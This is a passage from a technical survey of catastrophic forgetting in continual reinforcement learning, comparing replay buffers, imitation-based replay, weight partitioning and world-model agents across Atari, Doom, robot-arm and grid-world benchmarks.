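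Privacy is one reason to use a small buffer. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can require companies to delete personal data, and a company's own rules may set a time limit. Prabhu and colleagues reply that a small buffer breaks such rules too, because it keeps some of the images, and that a learning algorithm shouldn't decide which ones. They add that deleting images doesn't remove them from a trained network, since researchers have reconstructed many training images from a network's weights alone. These are good objections to small buffers as a privacy measure, and the one about trained networks also applies to EWC and generated images. But a trainer who isn't allowed to keep the data still can't use simple replay from a full store.

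Memory is also limited on small devices. Verwimp and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures of people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling. A robot could avoid this by adapting to its home without a server, but it would then have little memory and computing power. On the smallest devices, reading and writing memory can account for up to 99% of the energy budget, so even replaying a stored image uses a lot of energy. The full store in Prabhu and colleagues' tests and the 50 epochs per task behind DER's largest gains would both be impractical on such devices.

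## Experiments with game-playing and control agents

In the image-classification experiments, the buffer's only purpose was to reduce forgetting of earlier tasks. An agent that learns from rewards often learns its current task from the same buffer, so keeping old experience can slow new learning. The agent also collects its own data, and scoring may differ between environments.

### What reinforcement learning adds to the problem

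Because an agent collects its own data, forgetting one skill can prevent it from practising others. If an agent in an adventure game forgets how to get through the first room, it stops reaching the later rooms and collects no new data about them.

Many agents also learn partly from their own predictions. They estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training reduces the temporal-difference (TD) error:

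δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The target is r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward the agent has just received, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The target therefore includes the network's own estimate for s′. If training on one part of a game makes that estimate less accurate, the error passes back to the situations that lead to s′.

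Differences in reward scale cause another problem. Suppose success is worth about 1,000 points in one game and 10 in another, and the network's estimates are off by 10% in both. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so nearly all the training signal comes from the first game. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that tasks with high rewards also dominate when a trainer merges old and new Q-values into one network. They compare policies instead of Q-values because action probabilities run from 0 to 1 in every environment.

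Off-policy agents typically store new experience in the replay buffer and draw whole batches from it. Unless the trainer separately sets how much of each batch comes from earlier environments, keeping more old data in the buffer reduces the current environment's share of each batch.

### Interference between stages of one game

Catastrophic interference can occur within a single environment. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, trained Rainbow, an agent that learns Q-values from a replay buffer and samples the items with the largest TD errors most often. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards, a version of Rainbow with an exploration bonus stopped improving at about 6,600 points. The researchers copied its network and trained the copy, starting every episode where the original had got stuck. The copy reached as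 many as 14,500 points. It had its own weights, so it could learn the later rooms without damaging the original's play in the earlier ones.

Copies of the standard Rainbow agent outperformed the original in 75% of the full set of Atari games, with a median gain of 25%. Training the original for twice as long gave a median gain of 3%, and doubling the size of its network gave at most 7%, so a lack of training or capacity doesn't explain the difference. In Montezuma's Revenge, the original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the point where it got stuck.

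The copy also began all its episodes at the sticking point, so it probably gathered much more experience of what lay beyond. This may explain some of the 25% gain. When Fedus and colleagues started the copies from a varied set of positions, the median gain was 12%.

Their other experiment isolates interference better. They divided games into stages by score, trained the network on one stage with the targets in the TD error held fixed, and measured the error on the others. In Pong, training on any stage generally reduced the error on all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five stages raised the error on the other four. In Breakout, training on later stages interfered more with earlier ones than the reverse.

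These agents had replay buffers, but the experience they sampled from them kept changing. In Montezuma's Revenge, Rainbow at first trained almost exclusively on the first stage, then on a mixture, and then only on the last stage. Once it had discovered all the stages, its samples shifted back and forth between them. Uniform random sampling doesn't fully solve this, because an agent that lingers at the limit of what it has learned fills the buffer with experience from there.

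### Mixing new and replayed experience

CLEAR, the method that Rolnick and colleagues introduced in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, fixes the mix of new and old experience in advance. It works as follows:

1. Many copies of the agent play the current environment and cut their play into short stretches.
2. Each copy stores its stretches in its part of the buffer. An item includes what the agent observed, what it did, what reward followed, the scores it gave to each possible action, and the reward it expected.
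3. Each copy draws a random old stretch from the buffer for every new one. The central learner then builds batches that are half new and half old.
4. The learner applies the same reinforcement-learning losses to both halves, with a correction for the fact that an older policy produced the replayed actions.
5. On the replayed half only, the learner also penalises the network for departing from its earlier action probabilities and reward estimates.

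The correction in step 4, called V-Trace, multiplies the effect of each replayed action by a weight

min(c, π(a) / μ(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives the action, μ(a) is the probability under the policy that originally took it, and c is a cap. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.9 and the current one gives it 0.6, the weight is 0.67. If the agent has mostly forgotten the skill and gives the action a probability of 0.01, the weight is 0.01, and the replayed action has almost no direct effect on the policy. The correction therefore weakens replay where the agent has forgotten most.

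The imitation penalty in step 5 has the opposite property, because it includes the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one, which grows as the two policies become less similar. For a choice between two actions, this divergence is 0.23 in the first case and 3.8 in the second. The penalty also keeps the policies similar, so the weights in step 4 stay closer to 1. Imitation would be harmful if the same actions began to have different effects, because it would push the agent to keep behaving in ways that no longer work.

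Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR by cycling repeatedly through three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. A network trained on all three tasks at once did about as well as three separate networks, so the tasks hardly conflicted and the drops in performance came from training on them in sequence. The table shows the average reward over the whole run.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
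|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| In turn, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 450 million frames | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR, 50 million | 30.8 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| CLEAR, 5 million | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without imitation | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |

The run lasted 900 million frames, so the three buffers could hold 50%, 6% and 0.6% of them. The scores were nearly the same with all three, although the learning curves show some forgetting with the smallest buffer. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the frames in that buffer, which it replayed about 90 times as often as those in the largest.

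The test was fairly easy to pass with a small buffer. Each task kept returning, so the network regularly got fresh experience of it, and averaging over the whole run smooths out temporary drops in performance. A buffer of five million frames can hold about 1.7 million for each of three tasks, but with a hundred environments it would hold only 50,000 for each.

### Storing everything or dividing up the weights

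With a large enough buffer, a trainer doesn't have to decide what to discard. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a simulated robot arm that learned ten tasks in turn, such as hammering, closing a tap and unplugging a peg, then repeated all ten. The arm trained on each task for one million steps each time, for 20 million in total.

The arm was trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic, needed only during training, estimates Q-values. Both learn from a replay buffer. Most of the methods emptied this buffer whenever the task changed, but one, Perfect Memory, kept all the data.

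PackNet protects old skills by giving each task its own share of the network's weights. When a task ends, the trainer keeps a fixed fraction of the weights, clears the rest, briefly retrains the kept weights so that they can do the task without the cleared ones, and freezes them. The next task can use the frozen weights but can change only the cleared ones. The agent must know which task it faces, and the trainer must know the number of tasks in advance to set the size of each share.

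| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| A-GEM (gradient correction) | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| All tasks at once | 0.51 | – | – |
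| All tasks at once, rewards rescaled | 0.65 | – | – |

Forward transfer compares how well the agent does while it is learning a task with how well a new agent does on that task alone. If P is the average success rate during training on the task and P₀ is the new agent's, then

forward transfer = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

A score of zero means earlier tasks made no difference. If a new agent averaged 60% success while learning, a score of −1.34 would mean the agent trained on earlier tasks averaged about 6%. Perfect Memory had a low forgetting score because the agent hardly learned anything.

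One likely reason is that the buffer held too little data from the current task. When the twentieth task begins, the buffer holds 19 million steps of earlier tasks. After 100,000 new steps, only about one item in 190 comes from the current task, and the average share over the whole task is about 2.5%. Rolnick and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained CLEAR on replayed data alone. Agents did markedly worse on a new task when it came late in training than when it came early, because it had a smaller share of the buffer. The timing made no difference when half of each batch was reserved for new experience.

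Wołczyk and colleagues instead suspect the critic. They got better results when they protected only the actor and let the critic adapt freely to the current task. Replay can't easily do this because it trains both the actor and the critic on old data. The critic also seems to learn poorly when reward scales differ between tasks, since rescaling the rewards raised success from 0.51 to 0.65 in joint training on all tasks. PackNet did even better, probably because its critic learns one task at a time. Joint training is therefore not a reliable upper limit on performance in reinforcement learning, though it usually is for image tasks.

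A Perfect Memory agent did much better in *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark based on the video game Doom. On two sequences of four tasks, with 200,000 steps per task, it scored 0.89 on both, compared with 0.92 and 0.87 for PackNet. Tomilin and colleagues also found that protecting the critic does harm, yet replaying all past data to both the actor and the critic worked well here. Crowding is the more likely cause of the difference. With four tasks of equal length, the current task's data makes up about 14% of the buffer on average during the last task, compared with 2.5% with twenty tasks.

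Even with four tasks, Perfect Memory took 16 times as much memory and nearly twice as long, and it needed too much memory to run on eight. A method that kept only some old samples and trained the policy to imitate them scored 0.92 and 0.89 on the two eight-task sequences, compared with 0.91 and 0.82 for PackNet. The imitation method's results support CLEAR's approach of learning new tasks from new data and keeping old skills by imitation.

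PackNet's main limitation, like a replay buffer's, is that tasks must share a fixed capacity. The network in Continual World has about 200,000 weights, so an equal split gives each of 20 tasks about 10,000 weights and would give each of 100 tasks only about 2,000. PackNet also wastes weights on repeated tasks. Its performance dropped when the sequence of ten tasks repeated, even though the network already contained weights for all of them.

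### When old data leaves the buffer

Most buffers are too small to keep everything, and an ordinary off-policy agent discards its oldest data first. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed the effect in a simulated car that learned perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel parking in turn, with 500,000 steps per task. They compared SAC, which had a FIFO buffer of one million items, with PPO, an on-policy method that discards its data after each round of training, and with an agent that practised in a learned model of the environment.

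The success rates of PPO and the model-based agent in perpendicular parking fell sharply as soon as training moved to diagonal parking. SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million and then began to lose it. The table shows how much perpendicular parking data SAC's buffer still held.

| Steps so far | Current task | Buffer share from perpendicular parking |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | End of perpendicular | 100% |
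| 1,000,000 | End of 25° diagonal | 50% |
| 1,250,000 | Halfway through 50° diagonal | 25% |
| 1,500,000 | End of 50° diagonal | 0% |

The buffer filled at step one million. Performance started to fall while about a quarter of each batch still came from perpendicular parking. A possible reason is that the remaining items were from late in that task, when the agent rarely made mistakes, so they contained little about how to recover from one. But the timing is only approximate, and the network was also learning a third task by then.

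Nolle and colleagues then chose a task at random for each episode and trained for the same total of two million steps. All three agents reached about the same success rates as agents trained on one task each. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and forgetting came from the absence of old data. PPO, which has no long-term buffer, retained its skills because it kept returning to every environment. The experiment is weaker evidence that a large buffer would work equally well, because each task supplied fresh experience throughout training, which stored data can't do. Continual World also shows that a full store of past data can slow new learning.

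None of the agents learned to parallel park well, even when they trained on nothing else. PPO levelled off at around 60% success after a million steps. The researchers had designed the reward for perpendicular parking, and it gave a low score to a car facing the wrong way in a parallel space, although either direction was acceptable. PPO learned the task only after they corrected this and retuned its settings. Agents that trained on parallel parking first also did worse later on the three easier tasks. Anyone who saw only the final scores could easily mistake the effects of a badly designed reward for forgetting.

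Nolle and colleagues also added Elastic Weight Consolidation to PPO, but it helped only slightly. The agent's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of training without it, and by 76 points with the best settings.

*CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026) provides simulated robots for studying forgetting over many more tasks. Its benchmarks include a small wheeled robot that follows coloured lines or decides which objects to push, with 150 variants of each task. Consecutive tasks share three of their four variants, so old material disappears gradually. Simplified versions give the robot cleaner inputs and fewer actions, so that the main difficulty is learning many tasks in sequence.

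### Using one learner for new skills and another for old ones

Another solution is to let one network learn the current task freely and store old skills in another. Sun and colleagues propose a method with a fast learner and a meta learner. The fast learner trains on each environment with an ordinary buffer, which it then empties. Near the end of training on each environment, it also saves about 1% to 2% of the data, consisting of situations it meets and the actions it takes, in a small permanent buffer. The meta learner then trains to imitate the saved actions from every environment so far.

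When training moves to another environment, the method briefly tests the meta learner, the previous fast learner and a new random network, and uses the best of them as the starting point or guide. It chose the meta learner 95% of the time when it had seen the environment before.

In one test, agents played three simplified Atari games in random order, switching every 500,000 steps over 3.5 million steps. A DQN (a standard Q-learning agent) with an enlarged buffer forgot more than one that simply continued training, though their error ranges overlapped. Sun and colleagues restarted the large-buffer agent's weights at each switch, so it had to relearn old games from stored data alone. It averaged 10.7 in Breakout, 3.2 in Space Invaders and 1.2 in Freeway, while the meta learner averaged 14.5, 18.7 and 1.7.

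The better version of the method had a 77% success rate on three sequences of ten robot-arm tasks from the same source as Continual World, compared with 49% for PackNet and 4% for an agent that continued training without protection. It forgot slightly more than PackNet, which forgets nothing, but it learned new tasks better. The method requires a signal when the environment changes, and all environments must share the same situations and actions, so it is not yet suitable for a mixture of games, robots and coding tests.

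A trainer can also store finished policies instead of data. Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, evolve small networks by mutation and selection and keep frozen copies of the best. Their agent detects a change in the physics, such as stronger gravity, and retrieves a copy that worked under similar conditions. It succeeded in 83% of episodes across five versions of CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The networks for this game have only six hidden units, so each takes about as much memory as a few stored steps of play. The agent adapted more slowly than PPO on CartPole and earned lower returns than SAC on a simulated running task.

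### Plasticity loss and continual backpropagation

The methods above try to preserve old skills, but a network can also lose its ability to learn new ones. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) describes this loss of plasticity as gradual and finds that it depends strongly on how abruptly tasks change. Networks kept this ability longer when one task blended into the next, so tests with sudden switches may exaggerate the problem.

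One cause is that many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes one of these units to output zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, and ordinary training can't bring it back. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes a broader version, in which a network's internal representations shrink to fewer dimensions as it trains on more tasks. It links this collapse to slower learning and the eventual loss of old knowledge.

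Continual backpropagation is a remedy for plasticity loss. It trains the network by gradient descent as usual, but also replaces the parts it estimates to be least useful with new ones. Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning pioneer, helped develop it and has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In October 2026 the two discussed their plans on a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The firm's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises Sutton's view that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm.

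Continual backpropagation addresses the loss of plasticity, but agents that can still learn well also forget. Tomilin and colleagues cycled an SAC agent through four Doom tasks ten times, and it learned each task as well in the last cycle as in the first. When SAC trained on the same four tasks in sequence without protection against forgetting, its forgetting score was 0.71. In Continual World, the unprotected agent learned new tasks faster than an agent starting from scratch but lost nearly everything it had learned earlier. In the parking experiment, agents forgot perpendicular parking while they successfully learned diagonal parking.

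Replacing the least useful parts of a network could even increase forgetting, because a part that serves only an old environment appears unused while the network trains on a new one. In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, the output is w₁ + w₂ in environment A and w₁ in environment B. The second weight has no effect on the output during training on B, so a rule that judged usefulness by recent data would replace it. Resetting it to zero would lower the output in A from 1 to 0, when the correct output is 2. In a large network the effect may be small, because many parts serve several environments and the algorithm replaces only a few at a time.

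Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, compared continual backpropagation with ordinary training, Elastic Weight Consolidation and a general penalty on large weights, over sequences of up to 30 image-classification tasks. They measured how closely each class's output weights aligned with its average internal representation. Alignment declined under all four methods, but the decline levelled off after a few tasks with continual backpropagation and grew most under ordinary training. This suggests that continual backpropagation keeps a network's parts better coordinated, but alignment doesn't measure how much accuracy the network kept on old tasks.

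The ideas behind the algorithm might still help in two ways. First, a measure of usefulness could identify parts to protect as well as parts to replace. This would be a form of weight protection and would need some record of what mattered in earlier environments. Second, an agent that keeps its ability to learn might relearn old tasks quickly. In Rolnick and colleagues' Atari experiments, even an agent with no protection quickly regained its earlier scores when old tasks returned. If an agent can always return to its old environments and can tolerate a short period of poor performance, keeping its ability to learn may be enough. A robot that has to perform an old task correctly the first time would still need to retain the skill.

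## Experiments that replay experience to a learned model of the environment

The agents in the previous section learned their policies or Q-values directly from stored experience. A world-model agent instead uses that experience to train a network, the world model, to predict the environment, and then trains its policy on the predictions.

### How a world-model agent uses its buffer

Most of these experiments use DreamerV2 or DreamerV3, two versions of an agent that learns from images. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, describe its training as a cycle of three steps:

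1. The policy acts in the environment, and the agent stores what it observed, what it did and what reward followed.
2. The trainer draws stretches of stored experience at random and trains the world model on them. The model compresses each image into a compact internal state and learns to predict the next state and the reward.
3. Starting from situations in the buffer, the world model generates imagined play, with the current policy choosing the actions. The trainer adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

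A world model can still learn from old data because a stored step records how the environment responded to an action, which doesn't depend on the policy that chose it. If the action was to open a door, for instance, the door still leads to the next room. CLEAR trains its policy on the stored action itself, so it must give that action little weight if the current policy would rarely choose it. A world model can be trained on the same step at full weight. A policy trained inside the world model then learns from actions it chose itself, so they need no such correction.

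The buffer also supplies the starting states for the simulated rollouts used to train the policy. Once an environment's data have left the buffer, the policy no longer trains on that environment, even if the world model could still predict it.

Stored data become misleading if the environment itself changes. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV2 to reach one of two targets, worth 4 and 2 points. They then cut the better target's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in the area around it. With a large first-in, first-out (FIFO) buffer, the agent still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for that target, because the buffer mixed old and new data. With a small one, it correctly predicted 1 but forgot the rest of the environment, including the other target. When they discarded the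 oldest item near each new one, instead of the oldest item overall, the agent adapted almost perfectly.

That solution permanently erases the old reward, which is harmful if the old version of the environment returns. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, point out that if the same action in the same situation has different results in two tasks, no single model can predict both unless it receives information about which task it is in. This is the conflict problem from the theory section.

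### Continual-Dreamer and the size of the buffer

In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) let DreamerV2 keep its replay buffer as training moved between environments. They used three Minigrid tasks, which are small grid worlds that give a reward only at the goal. The agent had to unlock a door, find a way past walls and avoid lava, with 750,000 steps per task. Its buffer of two million transitions could hold nearly all the experience from the run.

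| Agent | Steps per task | Final average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 750,000 | 0.72 | −0.11 |
| CLEAR | 750,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| CLEAR | 7,500,000 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

CLEAR forgot almost nothing in either run, so the table mainly shows that DreamerV2 learns from far fewer steps. DreamerV2's results also varied a lot across 20 seeds (repeat runs with different random starting points), with a standard deviation of 0.24 in the final average.

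Kessler and colleagues then repeated the sequence with smaller buffers and a million steps per task:

- **One million transitions (a third of all steps).** Agents could learn the hardest task, the locked door, and reservoir sampling reduced forgetting.
- **100,000 transitions (3%).** Agents learned less well, but reservoir sampling still reduced forgetting.
- **10,000 transitions (0.3%).** Performance was again poor, and Kessler and colleagues report no benefit from reservoir sampling.

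A version of DreamerV2 with an exploration bonus, which rewards it for reaching situations that the world model predicts badly, could not learn properly with either of the two smaller buffers. A tiny buffer makes it harder to learn the current task as well as to remember earlier ones, because the world model has only a few thousand steps to learn from, and reservoir sampling then has little skill to preserve.

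Reservoir sampling also helped on four harder tasks from Minihack, which is based on the game NetHack. The buffer held one million transitions from a run of four million steps. DreamerV2 with its usual FIFO buffer forgot some of the early tasks, and reservoir sampling reliably reduced this forgetting. Kessler and colleagues call this combination Continual-Dreamer.

Their sample was less uniform than the theory of reservoir sampling implies, because they stored whole episodes of varying length. An agent that has mastered a task finishes quickly, while its first attempts at a new task can run to the limit of 100 steps, so each new episode pushes out several old ones. Reservoir sampling also failed when one task was much longer than the other. After 400,000 steps on one task and 2.4 million on the next, with a buffer of 400,000, the agent forgot the first task much as it did with FIFO. A uniform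 sample would have kept about a seventh of the buffer for the first task.

On eight Minihack tasks, a larger buffer reduced forgetting and raised the average score, but the agent learned new tasks more slowly and failed to learn the hardest ones. This resembles the crowding in Continual World.

One response is to replay new or poorly predicted data more often. Kauvar and colleagues give each stored step a priority that falls each time the model trains on it and rises with the model's error. This raised DreamerV3's score in the survival game Crafter from 14.5 to 19.4. Kessler and colleagues also favoured uncertain data, but calculated each episode's priority only once, before storing it, and their agents forgot a lot and scored poorly. Kauvar and colleagues mainly tested how quickly an agent adapts to change, not whether it keeps old skills, so the two results don't conflict.

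### Two buffers instead of one

ARROW, which Alyahya and colleagues built on DreamerV3, limits crowding by dividing its storage in two. A short-term FIFO buffer holds the latest 262,144 observations, and a long-term buffer of the same size keeps a reservoir sample of all experience so far. Each training batch comes from one of the two buffers, chosen with equal probability.

ARROW stores experience in stretches of 512 steps, and each buffer holds 512 stretches. If it stored whole episodes, a small buffer could fill up with a few long ones that represent their environment badly. When an episode leaves a remainder shorter than 512 steps, ARROW joins it to the start of the next episode and marks the boundary.

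By design, at least half of the training data comes from the current game on average. At the end of six equally long games, the current game supplies about 58% of the data (all of the short-term buffer and a sixth of the long-term one), and each earlier game supplies about 8%. With a hundred games, each earlier game would supply 0.5%, from about five stored stretches of play.

The same group had tested this design on shorter sequences with the predecessor, WMAR (Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo, 2024, *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*). WMAR learned four Atari games with a forgetting score of 0.07, compared with 0.67 for DreamerV3 with the same total storage, but DreamerV3 learned new games faster. On four versions of the platform game CoinRun, the two agents were nearly equal.

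### Results on Atari and CoinRun

Alyahya and colleagues trained ARROW on six Atari games with little in common: Ms. Pac-Man, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Frostbite, Seaquest and Enduro. They also used six versions of CoinRun, which add visual changes one after another, such as plain backgrounds or a camera that no longer follows the player. They ran each set in a default order and in reverse, with about 1.5 million frames per game and five seeds. DreamerV3 had a single FIFO buffer with as much storage as ARROW's two buffers combined.

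The table gives medians over the seeds. Scores are normalised against an ARROW agent trained on each game alone. Forward transfer compares an agent's average score while learning a game with the single-game agent's average, so −0.19 means 19% lower.

| Test | Forgetting, ARROW | Forgetting, DreamerV3 | Forward transfer, ARROW | Forward transfer, DreamerV3 | Final average, ARROW | Final average, DreamerV3 |
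|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, default order | 0.12 | 2.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Atari, reversed | 0.26 | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| CoinRun, default order | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| CoinRun, reversed | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

On Atari, DreamerV3 ended close to random play in both game orders. Its buffer holds about a third of one game's data, so new data has replaced everything from a game by a third of the way through the next. ARROW kept more than half of the single-game agents' performance.

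ARROW's forgetting score in the default order is nearly twenty times lower than DreamerV3's, but this ratio probably exaggerates its advantage. DreamerV3's average loss was above 1, which means it had far outscored the single-game agent in at least one game before it lost the skill. Alyahya and colleagues mention DreamerV3's unusually high scores in Frostbite, where the single-game agent reached only 298 points. A few very good runs in one game could therefore explain much of DreamerV3's forgetting and its high forward transfer. In the reversed order, ARROW's forgetting was about a third of DreamerV3's, but even that difference is uncertain because the middle half of the seeds ranged from 0.22 to 1.01 for ARROW and from 0.74 to 0.98 for DreamerV3.

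ARROW learned new Atari games more slowly than DreamerV3 when the games came in the default order, but faster when the order was reversed.

On CoinRun in the default order, DreamerV3 forgot more than ARROW but had learned each version better, so it finished with a higher average, although the ranges overlap. Alyahya and colleagues put more weight on a worst-case score, which uses the lowest point each old skill reached after training. ARROW leads on this score in every test. The worst-case score matters most if the agent may need an old skill at any moment.

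The model-free baseline was a version of Soft Actor-Critic with the same storage but no world model. It is the off-policy agent from the first section that learned almost nothing on Atari and so had almost nothing to forget. Its final average on Atari was −0.01 in both orders, and none of the settings tried in a search worked reliably. It learned CoinRun and forgot little of it, but its final average on CoinRun was the lowest of the three in both orders.

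### Returning to each game once

Alyahya and colleagues also split the same total training time into two cycles, so that the agent trained on every game twice, for half as long each time. Between the two visits to an Atari game, ARROW's normalised score fell by 0.08 and DreamerV3's fell by 1.12. By the end of the second visit, ARROW's score was 2.45 times its score after the first, while DreamerV3 reached only 73% of its earlier score. ARROW's final average was 0.69 and DreamerV3's was 0.01.

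Alyahya and colleagues accept that the first visits may have been too short for ARROW to learn the games properly, so part of its gain may come from more training. The DreamerV3 result is more informative because DreamerV3 returned to each game only once, after five others, and ended near random play, whereas the parking agents switched task at every episode. Revisiting environments can therefore replace stored data only if the visits are frequent enough.

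### How to divide the storage

Another experiment kept total storage fixed and varied the long-term buffer's share. The table shows the Atari results, with the interquartile range across seeds in brackets.

| Long-term share | Forgetting, default order | Forgetting, reversed | Final average, default order | Final average, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.34 (0.33 to 0.35) | 0.25 (0.19 to 0.34) | 1.26 (0.53 to 1.36) | 0.48 (0.44 to 1.66) |
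| 50% | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.22) | 0.26 (0.22 to 1.01) | 0.55 (0.50 to 0.69) | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.06) |
| 75% | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.19) | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.72) | 0.64 (0.60 to 2.16) |

In the default order, more long-term storage clearly reduced forgetting, but it also slowed learning. Forward transfer fell from −0.09 to −0.47 as the share of long-term storage rose from 25% to 75%. The final averages overlap too much to identify a best split from five seeds. On CoinRun, most differences were also within the variation between seeds.

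The experiment did not test an agent with only a long-term buffer, which would be the closest match to Continual-Dreamer. It therefore shows that adding a uniform sample of past experience to a FIFO buffer helps, but not whether two buffers are better than a single reservoir.

### Reward scales and other weak points

ARROW depends on information a trainer may not have. Before training, Alyahya and colleagues ran each Atari game separately and chose a fixed multiplier for its rewards.

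| Game | Single-game score | Multiplier | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,540 | 0.05 | 77 |
| Boxing | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Crazy Climber | 109,245 | 0.001 | 109 |
| Frostbite | 298 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 0.5 | 220 |
| Enduro | 707 | 0.5 | 354 |

Scaling reduces the ratio of the highest score to the lowest from about 1,200 to about six. Differences in scale matter because a single policy learns from all the games. In the WMAR experiments, Yang and colleagues found that when reward scales differed by a factor of about 100, the agent learned only the game with the larger rewards. They tried an automatic method that compresses large values, but it hurt learning on individual games.

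Alyahya and colleagues say ARROW needs no task labels, since the reward multipliers are fixed in advance. But the training system must still apply the right multiplier to each game, and a new environment has no multiplier until someone trains an agent on it. Their single-game runs took about six hours each on one graphics processor, so a hundred environments would take about 600 hours. They suggest trying methods that normalise rewards during training. The CoinRun versions all share one reward structure and needed no scaling.

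The evidence on task order is also limited. Alyahya and colleagues tested only two of the 720 possible orders of the six games, and the two gave quite different results for both agents.

They left CLEAR out of the comparison because its smallest published buffer, five million frames, is about ten times the size of theirs. A poor result with the smaller buffer might not have shown what CLEAR can do at its best, but someone training with little storage would still want to see it. The Minigrid results suggest that CLEAR would have kept its skills but learned slowly, because it needed ten times as many steps there to approach DreamerV2's score.

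### Whether the world model or the policy forgets

WMAR and ARROW rely on the hypothesis that an accurate world model will preserve the policy. Nijjer (2026) tested this in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* by training DreamerV3 on four Minigrid tasks in sequence, with a replay buffer that never discarded anything. The agent still performed well on three tasks but lost much of its skill at the second, SimpleCrossing, where its final scores in three runs were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25.

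Nijjer checked the world model by comparing the reward it predicted at steps that had earned a reward with the reward it predicted at steps that had not. At the end of training, the gap between the two predictions was 99%, 106% and 101% of its size just after the agent learned SimpleCrossing. The world model could still predict which steps earned a reward, but the policy could no longer solve the task.

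Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined play, with no new experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. In one, the score reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, and in another it dropped to zero and performance on another task also fell. Copying the best quarter of the imagined attempts restored the skill in all three runs, within 2,000 to 7,500 updates. This fits the results from CLEAR, where imitation protected old skills, and from Continual World, where protecting only the actor worked better than protecting both the actor and the critic.

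The resulting method, dream rehearsal, regularly pauses training on a new task so that the policy can imitate its best imagined attempts at each old one. The agent passed all four tasks in all three runs, and all eight tasks in a longer sequence. Imitating successful real episodes from the buffer also worked, but scores on SimpleCrossing averaged 0.68, compared with 0.82 when the policy imitated imagined episodes.

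Choosing which imagined attempts to copy was difficult. In a task with lava, episodes lasted about ten steps but imagined play ran for 15, so the scoring included steps after the agent had died. As a result, 10% to 38% of the copied attempts ended in lava. Nijjer corrected this by ignoring everything after the predicted end of an episode and ranking attempts that earned a predicted reward above those that only seemed promising.

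Nijjer's experiment used small grid worlds with three runs per method, and its unlimited buffer makes the world model easier to learn than in ARROW. The method also has to know when the task changes, because it stores episodes by task. It makes 50 updates per old task for every 2,000 steps of new experience, which would be 4,950 updates on the hundredth environment. The experiment doesn't show which part of ARROW forgets, and Alyahya and colleagues measured only game scores.

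### Keeping a world model without stored experience

A world model can both learn from old experience and generate it. *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal* (2019) applied Robins's pseudorehearsal to an agent with a world model, without dividing the agent's experience into separate tasks.

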